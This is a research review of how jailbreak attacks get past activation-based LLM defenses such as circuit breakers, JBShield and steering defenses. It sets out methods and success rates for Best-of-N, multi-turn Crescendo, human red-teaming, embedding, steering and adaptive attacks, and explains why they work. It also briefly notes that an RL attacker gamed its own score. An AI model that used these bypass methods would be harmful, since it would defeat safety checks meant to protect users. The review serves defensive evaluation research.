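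The 65 successes were also concentrated in 10 requests. If every request had been equally hard, they would have been spread across about 61. This suggests that more suffixes of the same kind would have broken few additional requests. A Beta model matched to the two counts predicts that 10,000 suffixes per request would break only about 4% of requests. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 10 broken requests, and the Beta model tends to underestimate attackers' success. Suffixes written for the same request may also resemble each other and succeed together, which would exaggerate the differences between requests. Still, rerouting seems to have both lowered the risk from this attack and slowed its growth as attempts increased.

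### Why both results can hold

Best-of-N had up to 50 times as many attempts per request, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the 520 requests had been equally hard and the attempts independent, 50 times as many attempts would have raised the success rate from 1.9% to

1 − (1 − 0.019)^50 ≈ 62%

Any differences in difficulty make the increase smaller, and the concentration of successes suggests they were large. The calculation has a wide margin of error because only 10 requests were broken, but it gives little reason to expect rates like 78% or 89% from the same suffixes.

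The type of variation probably matters more. Kumar and colleagues also tested commercial models without circuit breakers, using a generator trained on suffixes that had worked against four older open models. With 200 suffixes per request, it jailbroke GPT-4o on 18% of 50 requests and GPT-4o mini on 24%. The fitted curves for Best-of-N give about 64% and 76% at 200 attempts. The studies used different requests and judges, and possibly different versions of the models. Even so, a low success rate with generated suffixes doesn't imply a low rate with random changes, whether or not the model has circuit breakers.

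A likely reason is that the suffixes exploit weaknesses of particular models. The generator used against the rerouted Llama 2 was trained against the undefended version and received no feedback from the rerouted one. If rerouting removed those weaknesses, most of that training became useless. Best-of-N's random changes are not tuned to any model, so they have no such advantage to lose. They also alter the harmful request itself, which a suffix leaves intact. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that circuit breakers have trouble detecting harmful activations unlike those in their training data, and that their own few new successes exploited this.

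The two studies probably also defended different models. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, while the remark about slope compares circuit breakers with Llama 3, and rerouting may not work equally well on both. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested circuit breakers on both model families with a large collection of jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate fell from 21.15% to 11.15% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 16.43% to 14.80% on Llama 3 8B.

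Differences in how the models produced their answers may also have contributed. In the suffix test, the target always chose its most probable next token, whereas Best-of-N samples answers at random, so rare harmful answers can appear. The suffix test also cut answers off after 100 tokens, which could hide harm that appears later in an answer. The cutoff could also hide the point where a rerouted model turns to gibberish, making the answer look more harmful than it was.

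The choice of judge could also account for part of the gap. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less widely used languages, the average success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% by a language model that scored the content of the answers. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks using equal numbers of answers and judges that have been checked for accuracy. Researchers would need to test both kinds of variation on the same rerouted model under those conditions to settle the question for circuit breakers.

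The suffix test is good evidence that rerouting can withstand hundreds of attempts of one kind, but it doesn't show that rerouting withstands as many attempts of other kinds. If Hughes and colleagues are right about circuit breakers, rerouting doesn't withstand thousands of random attempts.

### Newer defenses

Attack success rates at hundreds or thousands of black-box attempts per request don't seem to be available for RepBend, the triplet loss, ReFAT, latent adversarial training or activation consistency training. This is a serious gap because several of these defenses outperformed rerouting in tests with few attempts. The closest test gave a trained attacker 40 attempts per request against activation consistency training, which is not a substitute for testing thousands of random variations.

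In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. They ran five existing attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, saved every intermediate prompt and sampled many answers to each. With the same amount of computation, dividing the effort between improving prompts and sampling answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points and changed which models looked safest. The 37 points are the largest gain in the whole study, so they don't show how much repeated sampling weakens circuit breakers in particular. Beyer and colleagues also note that sampling becomes worthwhile on more robust models only after the attacker has spent more effort on the prompt. An attacker who only resends unimproved prompts may therefore do worse against such models.

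*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a new test of a defense that detects jailbreaks from activations, but its main attack is white-box and uses gradients, so it doesn't fill the gap either.

Wang and colleagues used 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods for 50 harmful requests, or about 1,400 prompts per request. Their defense, JPU, searches for jailbreak prompts that currently work on the model, traces the internal connections involved, and retrains those connections to move the activations toward those of safe answers. It reduced the attack success rate to 4.44% on Llama 2 and 12.20% on Llama 3, lower than with circuit breakers on both models. However, JPU may have had an advantage because the attacks used to train it drew on the same collection of 50 requests as the test.

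These figures must be shares of prompts, because a share of 50 requests could only be a multiple of 2%. ASR@N therefore can't be calculated from them. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a rate of 14.80% means that more than 10,000 prompts succeeded. If each request had the same number of prompts, those successes could be concentrated in as few as 8 of the 50 requests or spread across all of them. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in about 1,400 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

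## Why ordinary text can slip past a defense on activations

Representation rerouting assumes that the representation behind a harmful output is, as Zou and colleagues write, "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Simko and colleagues built their triplet-loss defense on the same idea, that the activations of a harmful answer stand for the same concept even if its format changes.

Attention gives some reason to doubt this assumption. It adds information from earlier tokens to every token's vector, so the same sentence has different activations after a long, friendly conversation than after a blunt request. The assumption can still hold if the part of the activation that marks harm stays much the same. According to the coverage explanation, a defense fails because the earlier text changes that part too, so training protects only against harmful text in contexts similar to those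 of the training examples.

### Skilled attackers with a chat window

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The red-teamers saw only text. They couldn't edit the model's earlier answers or write the start of its next one, but they could choose among three levels of randomness and send as many messages as they liked.

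The test covered 240 HarmBench requests, and a red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each. After a partial success, a second red-teamer started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. A jailbreak counted only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks, four black-box and two gradient-based, on the three defenses they could download.

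| Defense on Llama 3 8B | Human red-teamers | At least one of six automated attacks | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% (three attacks, from the 2024 paper) | 16.5 minutes |

DERTA trains the model's text output, teaching it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, and has no loss on activations. The two downloadable defenses that do work on activations, rerouting and latent adversarial training, were much harder to break with automated attacks, and rerouting also held up best against human red-teamers. But automated results predicted human results poorly. The two defenses looked about equally strong in automated tests, yet red-teamers broke latent adversarial training far more often than rerouting.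 Cygnet had the best automated scores, but red-teamers still broke it more often than plain rerouting.

Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing these figures. At least six red-teamers worked on each defense, but the group changed and their skills varied. The human attackers could use several turns and different levels of randomness, and they had a time limit, whereas automated attacks generally have a limit on steps or computation. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, but nobody tested whether the same people could have succeeded in one. The human test also didn't include the undefended Llama 3, so it can't show how much each defense helped.

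Careless judging probably did not inflate the human success rates. In the attacks on rerouting, GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted. Without that final filter, the success rate would have been about 58%.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft automated this kind of attack. They used Crescendo, a method that starts with harmless-looking questions and builds on the model's own answers. One language model wrote the messages and another scored the results. The researchers ran 20 conversations for each of ten harmful objectives against Llama 3 8B and its rerouted version. Each conversation could last ten turns, and the attacker could take back a failed message and try another up to ten times. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of conversations with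 the original model and 54.2% with the rerouted one.

The success rates for single objectives are not multiples of 5%, so some conversations apparently went unscored. For the rerouted model, the published figures fit 83 successes in 153 scored conversations. If all the unscored conversations were failures, its success rate would be about 42%. With samples of this size, the 10-point gap between the two models is close to the margin of error. Rerouting seemed to help a great deal on one objective, where the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, but on another the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%.

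By the automated scorer's count, each of the ten objectives had at least one success against the rerouted model, so an attacker with about 20 conversations per objective would have achieved them all. The scorer's results didn't always match the researchers' definition of success, so the true number may be lower.

In both studies, the attacker reads each answer and chooses the next message accordingly, whereas Best-of-N, a brute-force attack, makes random changes regardless of earlier answers. But either kind of attack needs only a chat window and one success, and the attacker can discard failures. Some of Li and colleagues' red-teamers described restarting a conversation, or returning to an earlier point, when the rerouted model began producing gibberish. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, warns that one attack may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions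 during the conversation or "simply a larger search budget". The human and Crescendo results don't separate these causes, so some of the success may come from repetition.

### The same answer after a longer conversation

To find out why rerouting missed these answers, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations that had succeeded against the rerouted model. They had conducted these conversations by hand to make sure the answers met their criteria. They kept each final harmful answer fixed and changed only the text before it, starting with just the last user message and adding earlier turns until the model had the full conversation. Any change in the answer's activations therefore had to come from the context.

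They measured the change with probes, small classifiers that label a token's activation as harmful or harmless. They trained the probes on 2,400 pairs of prompts and answers from the original circuit-breaker project's harmful set and 2,400 from its retain set. The probe for the original model used activations from the last layer. The one for the rerouted model used layer 20, where rerouting applies part of its loss. On test data of the same kind, the probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate.

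In both models, the probes tended to label less of the same answer harmful as the researchers added turns to the conversation. Most of the drop usually came with the first added turn. By the end of the conversation, the answer's activations were closer to those of harmless text than to those of harmful text. One of the five conversations did not show the sharp early drop, perhaps because its subject fell outside the harmful training set. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same harmful content, the probes consistently labeled more of the answer harmful.

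The researchers ran two further tests to see which part of the conversation mattered. In one, they pasted the whole history into a single user message. The probe results barely changed, and four of the five pasted conversations still got a harmful answer from the rerouted model. The accumulated text therefore seems to matter more than its division into turns. This attack would be awkward in practice because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation.

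In the other test, they prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier answers. In some conversations this raised the share of tokens labeled harmful, which suggests that the earlier, harmless answers had helped keep later text from being labeled harmful. In others it made little difference, so the user's messages probably had more influence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that each message in a Crescendo attack contains too little explicit harm to move the activations out of a "benign" region. The model complies, and its answer becomes part of the context for the next message. By the last turn, the model has enough context to write the harmful answer while still representing that answer as harmless.

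The evidence for this explanation is limited to five conversations, one attack method and two versions of one small model. All five attacks succeeded, so there were no failed ones for comparison. Part of the result for the rerouted model is also nearly inevitable. Rerouting disrupts activations until the text breaks down, so a coherent harmful answer must have activations that rerouting left largely intact. The same drop in the original model is more independent evidence, because that model was not rerouted.

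Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may also have responded to something other than harm. The probes were trained on single exchanges, which differ from long conversations in many ways. The researchers also seem to have split their data by token, so parts of the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets. This would make the probes look more accurate than they are on new text.

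Similarly, *GRAF* (2025) compared 157 harmful requests with harmless counterparts and found that the harmful ones moved slightly closer to the harmless ones as the dialogue history grew.

### Testing the coverage explanation

If rerouting fails in conversations because its training data contained too few of them, adding conversations should help. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained circuit breakers on data that included harmful multi-turn requests and answers. They also used the same collection of conversations for ordinary refusal training, which has no loss on activations. The first three columns show attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests from the PHTest test set.

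| Training | Crescendo | RedQueen | ActorAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 34.0% | 25.0% | 58.5% | 13.7% |
| Circuit breakers with conversations | 10.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 52.0% |
| Refusal training with conversations | 8.0% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 57.3% |
| X-Boundary | 10.0% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 28.7% |

The drop in successful attacks fits the coverage explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on conversations. Lu and colleagues compared their circuit breakers with the undefended model, not with circuit breakers trained only on single exchanges. Their 10% figure for Crescendo also can't be compared directly with the Microsoft team's 54.2%, because the two teams' results for the undefended model differ by a factor of almost two. ActorAttack is the weakest test of the three, since it comes from the same earlier paper as the training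 conversations.

The model with circuit breakers also refused more than half of the harmless requests, so it may have blocked some attacks by refusing more of everything. X-Boundary reduces this problem by adding a loss term that pushes the activations for refusals to right angles with those for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The model trained with X-Boundary was about as resistant to the attacks and refused far fewer harmless requests, though still twice as many as the undefended model. Ordinary refusal training stopped about as many attacks as circuit breakers did, which suggests that the choice of training data mattered more than working on activations.

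Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, can miss harmful requests that differ from those in their training set. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several models, each to separate one collection of harmful requests from one of harmless requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. On harmful requests from HarmBench, however, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29.0% or 7.5%, depending on which harmful collection they were trained on.

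The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure. A classifier for the same Llama model still labeled about 79% of the altered HarmBench requests harmful. That figure fell to 2% when the researchers reworded these innocent requests. The classifiers had apparently learned typical phrasing more than harm itself. Classifiers using simple word counts instead of activations did nearly as well on the familiar collections.

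These classifiers were trained on examples with little variety, and they classified requests, whereas rerouting mainly has to recognize harmful answers. But the result is still a reason not to treat the Microsoft team's 99.9% as proof that their probe recognized harm. Some red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study also had the impression that rerouting reacted to particular words, and reported that the model sometimes produced gibberish at such a word even when the question was harmless. These comments came from an optional survey, so they are only anecdotal.

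### Capital letters, translation and typos

The findings on long conversations may not explain why Best-of-N works. A long conversation surrounds a harmful answer with harmless text, while Best-of-N keeps the harmful request visible and randomly changes how it is written.

The most relevant measurement for rerouting comes from Simko and colleagues, who compared altered text with plain text. For the version of each request that rerouting affected least, it moved the activations on average 0.49 times as far as for plain text, measured by cosine distance. This ratio describes how far the defense moves an activation, not how far capital letters or translation move it. If rerouting turned the activation for plain harmful text by 90 degrees, a ratio of 0.49 would mean that it turned the activation for the altered text by only about 59 degrees.

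The researchers chose among ten altered versions of each request, five with random capital letters and five translated into French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Ukrainian. They did not report results for the two kinds of change separately, so the low averages could come mostly from translation, with random capitals having little effect.

The measurement is hard to apply to Best-of-N for two other reasons. The researchers altered both the request and the harmful answer. A Best-of-N attacker alters only the request, so the model may reply in ordinary spelling, and its answer could be closer to rerouting's training data than the ratio suggests. But an attacker can also try thousands of versions, and the lowest ratio among thousands can be well below the lowest among ten.

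Translation alone also rarely defeated the rerouted Llama 3 in the 2024 tests, succeeding 3.5% of the time. Work on refusal suggests that models handle harmful requests internally in much the same way across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) concluded that a refusal direction found in one safety-aligned language also controls refusal in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the English direction worked in almost every language tested, but that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik did not work reliably in any. Models' safety behavior is weak in those two languages, so the result is consistent with a defense being least dependable in languages with the least training.

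*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured the effect of small spelling changes more directly, though in models without rerouting. The typos were made by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. In three models, one typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect faded quickly, falling below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later.

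Small errors in a malicious message can help it get past a probe that reads a single token. On Llama 3.1 8B, about three such errors, mostly near the end of a message, reduced the share of malicious messages that the probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1% on clean text. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. When every second word contained a typo, the best of these probes lost about 4 points.

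Rerouting applies its loss throughout a harmful text, so in this respect it is more like the probes that read the whole message. A few typos in a request should have little direct effect on the activations of an answer that begins many tokens later, though changes scattered over the whole request could have a larger one.

Typos can also change whether a model refuses. David and colleagues compared answers to clean and misspelled versions of harmful requests, with the models always choosing the most probable next token. The decision changed in 27 of 294 comparisons, 15 times toward complying and 12 times toward refusing. On average, the typos made the models only slightly less safe, but an attacker who keeps trying can ignore the changes toward refusal and use any toward compliance.

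This shows how random variation can get past ordinary refusal training. It may also get past rerouting by moving activations outside the area covered by training, but that is still a conjecture, because none of these studies recorded a rerouted model's activations during a Best-of-N attack. An attack might instead succeed because the answer's wording varies by chance and rerouting disrupts some wordings less than others.

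Researchers could test the two explanations by sampling many new answers to a version of a request that had succeeded. That version should keep succeeding more often than versions that failed if the altered request itself weakens rerouting, but its advantage should largely disappear if the first success came from a lucky choice of words in the answer.

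## Robustness claims that later tests overturned

Developers first tested most representation-level defenses with existing attacks. Other teams have since retested several of these defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defense. Attack success rates that had been below 20% rose to about 50% or more. But most of these attackers had more access than a chat window gives, so a high success rate in a retest doesn't always mean that an outsider could do the same.

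### Circuit breakers and a better embedding attack

The first retest came in July 2024, when *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reexamined the embedding attack from the 2024 tests. The reported success rates looked suspiciously low because the attack sets no limit on how far it can move the model's input vectors, and in other areas of machine learning such an attack should always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that this rule may not transfer directly to language models.

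Schwinn and Geisler found two faults in the attack. Its results depended heavily on the optimizer's step size, and it started from filler text that the models kept repeating after an agreeable opening. An answer full of filler counts as a failed attack, so some of the apparent robustness probably came from a flaw in the test. They changed the optimizer and started from meaningful text, then reran the original team's evaluation code without further tuning. They also judged 20 answers per request, collected at regular intervals during the attack.

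| Test | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The last step was a form of repetition, and on both models it raised the success rate more than the better optimization had. A test that checks only one answer per request would miss this gain. If each answer had an independent 51.7% chance of success, five answers per request would be enough for a 97% success rate. But the 20 answers did not come from one fixed input, because the optimizer kept changing it. One likely reason for the gain is that the input that best produces an agreeable opening may then lead to gibberish, even though an earlier version led to a full answer.

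The HarmBench classifier judged the answers. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random answers by hand and found one false alarm, on a request for which other answers had succeeded. They found three missed successes among 20 answers the classifier had rejected. These results are reassuring, but the check was small. When Simko and colleagues later ran a different embedding attack on the rerouted Llama 3, the HarmBench classifier counted about three times as many successes as StrongREJECT did. The retest is therefore strong evidence that the 2024 figures were too low, but weaker evidence that every request got a useful harmful answer.

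Schwinn and Geisler point out that their attack also succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. They call the access it requires unrealistic for closed models and consider the attack relevant mainly to open-weight ones. They also recommend it as a sanity check, since a defense may seem to withstand an unlimited attack only because the attack was badly tuned.

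### A trained attacker against circuit breakers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a test of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original reports had given attack success rates near zero. Circuit breakers were the only representation-level defense in the group, and the attack on them succeeded for 100% of HarmBench requests.

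The attacker was a language model without safety training. In each session it wrote five prompts, and after each one it received the defended model's answer and a score for that answer before writing the next. Reinforcement learning updated the attacker's weights to favor prompts whose answers had scored well. Each request got 32 sessions, or 160 attempts. The researchers also gave the attacker the original paper's description of the defense.

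The study doesn't state which of its three levels of access this attack used, but the scoring method gives a good indication. Part of the score came from the HarmBench classifier, which needs only the text of the answer. The rest was the defended model's perplexity on a chosen harmful text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to the i-th of the text's n tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Calculating perplexity requires token probabilities but no gradients or activations, so the attack seems to belong at the middle access level, black-box with output scores.

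Those scores may be especially useful against rerouting. When an attack on a rerouted model fails, the answer often turns into gibberish, which gives the attacker little idea of what to change. A fall in perplexity from 400 to 100 would show progress even if the answer were still gibberish. The published result doesn't separate the effect of the scores from that of the text, so an attacker who sees only the text might do worse.

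Errors by the automated judge are unlikely to explain the 100% attack success rate, because Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand. They did so because an attacker trained on a score can learn to raise it without producing a harmful answer, which they saw happen against another defense. The attack also falls within the original claim, which covered only single-turn conversations, because the attacker sent a new prompt each time instead of continuing a conversation.

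Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, so their result does not show that circuit breakers can be broken with little computation. They argue that a defense offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard is reasonable for a determined attacker, but a company worried about thousands of crude guesses also needs to know how much a defense slows an attacker down.

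The same study shows how to measure this, though only for prompt injection. Its search attack, which used a language model to keep revising the most promising prompts, had up to 800 queries per case. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Defense | Success rate | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 99% | 14 |
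| PIGuard, a separate detector | 61% | 45 |

Nasr and colleagues count both Spotlighting and PIGuard as broken. Spotlighting hardly affected the attacker, while PIGuard roughly tripled the median number of queries and stopped 39% of the attacks within the limit. The medians understate PIGuard's effect because they leave out the failed attacks. But PIGuard also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from about 57% to 31%. Comparable figures for circuit breakers would show whether the 100% attack success rate took far more effort to reach than it would have without the defense.

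### Did circuit breakers train on known attacks?

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with two other defenses that train on existing attacks, and write that all three generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data. This describes circuit breakers poorly, because the training data for their rerouting method doesn't have to include any jailbreaks.

A narrower version of the criticism does apply, because rerouting learns from a fixed collection of harmful text and its training never searches for inputs that would get around it. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on image recognition found that adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new perturbations throughout training, and then only against the kinds it searched for. Their result therefore fits the coverage explanation, in which rerouting fails on harmful text unlike its training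 data. The 100% success rate doesn't depend on which label is right.

Latent adversarial training searches for new perturbations during training, but Nasr and colleagues did not test it. It has since performed poorly against an attack that changes activations directly.

### Steering defended models back toward compliance

Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, attacked 12 models that developers had specially trained to resist jailbreaks. The attacker can change a model's activations while it runs, but can't calculate gradients. At each layer, the attacker looks for a direction that separates compliance from refusal, then pushes the activations toward compliance.

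Earlier steering attacks found a direction in the model's activations by comparing harmful and harmless requests. Because these requests also differ in subject and tone, the direction reflected those differences too. Chen, Dong and Xie improved it over 20 rounds. In each round, they steered the model, had a judge decide which of its answers complied, and used the new activations to correct the direction.

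The attack was tested on 200 harmful requests. The table shows average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, given by the HarmBench classifier, which was not used to refine the directions. The older attack is RepE, a steering method.

| Model | Older steering attack | Attack with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defense | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, rerouting | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, RepBend | 0.01 | 0.86 |
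| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, no added defense | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B, rerouting | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, RepBend | 0.01 | 0.63 |

On Llama 3, none of the three defenses made much difference against the new attack, but rerouting and RepBend helped somewhat on Mistral. The older attack scored close to zero on all seven models, including the two undefended ones. An evaluator who ran only the older attack on the defended models could easily have mistaken the attack's weakness for the defenses' robustness.

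In 2024, Zou and colleagues reported success rates below 10% for their own activation attack on the two rerouted models. That attack worked on the undefended models, so these figures were better evidence than the near-zero scores in the table, but it didn't adapt to the defense. On the rerouted Llama 3, the new method scored 0.26 before any feedback. Adding several hundred more pairs of harmful and harmless requests raised this to 0.50, while feedback raised it to 0.83.

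These results also qualify Le and colleagues' finding that simple edits to activations recovered almost none of a rerouted model's blocked ability. They tested different models on multiple-choice science questions and did not refine a direction over many rounds of judged answers. Both the task and the quality of the direction could explain the difference.

The same attack broke AdaSteer, a defense that also works by steering. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) adjusted the strength of two steering vectors to each request and reported that this stopped 86% to 92% of attacks on average, depending on the model. Chen, Dong and Xie's attack scored 0.51 to 0.79 for harmfulness on the HarmBench classifier against the three AdaSteer models, and an older steering attack did about as well on two of them.

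### JBShield and its replacement

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) inspects the activations of each prompt without changing the model's weights. It is based on the idea that a model still detects the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but the jailbreak adds a second signal that pushes the model toward complying. The paper calls these two signals the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept.

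To find the toxic concept, they subtract the activations of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones and take the main direction of these differences. For the jailbreak concept, they do the same with jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. A new prompt receives a score for each concept, which is the cosine similarity between that concept's direction and the prompt's own shift from the relevant average. JBShield flags the prompt only if

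s_toxic ≥ T_toxic and s_jailbreak ≥ T_jailbreak

When the detector finds a jailbreak, a second component strengthens the toxic concept in the activations and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model gives a safe answer.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues reported that JBShield reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across five models and nine attacks. Its detector averaged 95% accuracy, but they had calibrated it on 30 examples of each kind of attack it was tested on, which assumes that the defender knows which attacks to expect. When they calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another, using Mistral, accuracy was mostly above 84%, but for one attack it was around 75%, with many false alarms.

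The paper also includes adaptive tests, which modified three existing attacks to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, with 50 prompts per attack for each model. None succeeded on Llama 3 8B, but one attack succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna 7B and another 14% of the time on Mistral 7B. The paper's text gives 0.4% as the average success rate for the attack that did best on Vicuna, but the rates in its table average 3.6%.

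Derya and Sunar, who wrote *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), tried again on Llama 3 8B. Their attacker knew the model's weights and everything about the detector, including its thresholds. They built the attack in stages, each time optimizing a string of tokens added to 100 HarmBench requests:

| What the attack suppressed | Requests with a candidate string | Success among those | Successes out of 100 |
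|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The toxic score only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The highest success rate in the main tests, 53.4%, excludes the 12 requests for which the attack produced no candidate. Across all 100 requests, the combined attack succeeded on no more than the simpler attack on the toxic score did. With JBShield's second component switched on, the combined attack's success rate fell to 30.7% of the requests with a candidate, or 27 of all 100. This lower rate may be the fairer comparison with the original 0%, because Zhang, Zhai and colleagues write that they designed their adaptive attacks to get past this component, although their table names only the detector.

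The attack works because JBShield flags a prompt only when its jailbreak score and toxic score are both above their thresholds, so the attacker has to lower just one of them. If both thresholds were 0.3, a prompt with a jailbreak score of 0.9 and a toxic score of 0.2 would pass. In the combined attack, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every candidate, but the toxic score fell below its threshold.

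Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then checks how unusual this set of numbers is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

f is the set of 15 numbers, μ is its average over example prompts, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If f were a single number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. RTV calculates one distance from harmless prompts and another from plain harmful prompts, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It can let a plain harmful request through because the model normally refuses it. Calibrating RTV requires no examples of jailbreaks.

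RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield when its threshold was set for about 5% false alarms, and 81% of them when it was set for 1%. An adaptive attacker who knew every detail of RTV succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed about 13 times as many optimization steps as the attack on JBShield. To stop the model from refusing, the attacker has to push the activations away from the refusal direction, but this also makes the 15 numbers differ from those of a harmless prompt.

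The 7% partly reflects a limit of 600 steps per request, since most attempts used all or nearly all of them. The successful attempts took 181 steps on average, so allowing more steps might not help much, but a different attack method might. RTV's designers also designed the attacks on it and tested only one model, so the result needs the same kind of outside retest that JBShield received.

### The case for adaptive evaluation

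Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers are repeating a mistake from earlier work on image classifiers. For years, researchers proposed defenses against deliberately altered pictures, and other teams kept breaking them with variants of known attacks. Developers who test a language model only on fixed collections of old jailbreaks can fit a defense to those examples, but real attackers can use different ones.

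A single working attack can disprove a claim of robustness, but a low success rate is convincing only to the extent that the testers tried hard to break the defense. Even an adaptive test can be too weak. JBShield's developers aimed their attacks at the right concepts and still measured a 0% success rate on Llama 3. Derya and Sunar couldn't find a detailed description or public code for those attacks, which made it hard to tell why the attacks had failed.

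Automated attacks can also miss attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues held a prompt injection competition with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also used to test their automated search attack, which succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the humans because it sets hundreds of people's attempts against a single run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them. The researchers recommend that developers attack their own defenses by hand and make them easy for others to test. Schwinn and Geisler say they were saved considerable work on their July 2024 retest because Zou and colleagues had released their models and code and helped with the retest.

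Adaptive tests with large budgets can make very different defenses look equally bad. If rerouting, RepBend and an undefended model all fail completely, the test doesn't show which would hold out longest against a weaker attacker. Reporting attack success rates at several budgets would be more informative, as would testing an undefended model under the same conditions.

### What carries over to an attacker who sees only text

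An attacker may need more access to a model to find an attack than to use it. For example, they can search for a prompt on a downloaded copy of the model and then send it to a hosted copy through an ordinary chat window.

| Retest | Access needed to find the attack | What the attacker then uses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | Weights and gradients | Vectors that may match no real text |
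| Trained attacker on circuit breakers | Answers and token probabilities | Ordinary text |
| Steering attack | Control of activations | Continued control of activations |
| Attack on JBShield | Gradients and the detector's thresholds | Text with an optimized string added |

The embedding and steering results are weak evidence of what an outsider could do. A chat service accepts only real tokens, and Chen, Dong and Xie state that steering can't be applied to a model that only accepts inputs. For models that accept images, they worked around this by altering images until a rerouted model's activations resembled those of the steered model, and reached a harmfulness score of 0.81. In 2024, Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 14.3% for altered images, although the two teams used different requests. Finding such an image requires gradients, but anyone can upload it afterward. Chen,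 Dong and Xie did not test whether the images also work on other models.

The attack on JBShield could carry over to a service that runs the same open model with the same detector, but an outsider who doesn't know the thresholds would need a string found against one version of the detector to work against another. Derya and Sunar's experiment doesn't test this. They recalibrated JBShield with five different numbers of examples and reran the attack against each version, and it succeeded on 38 to 59 of 100 requests, depending on the version.

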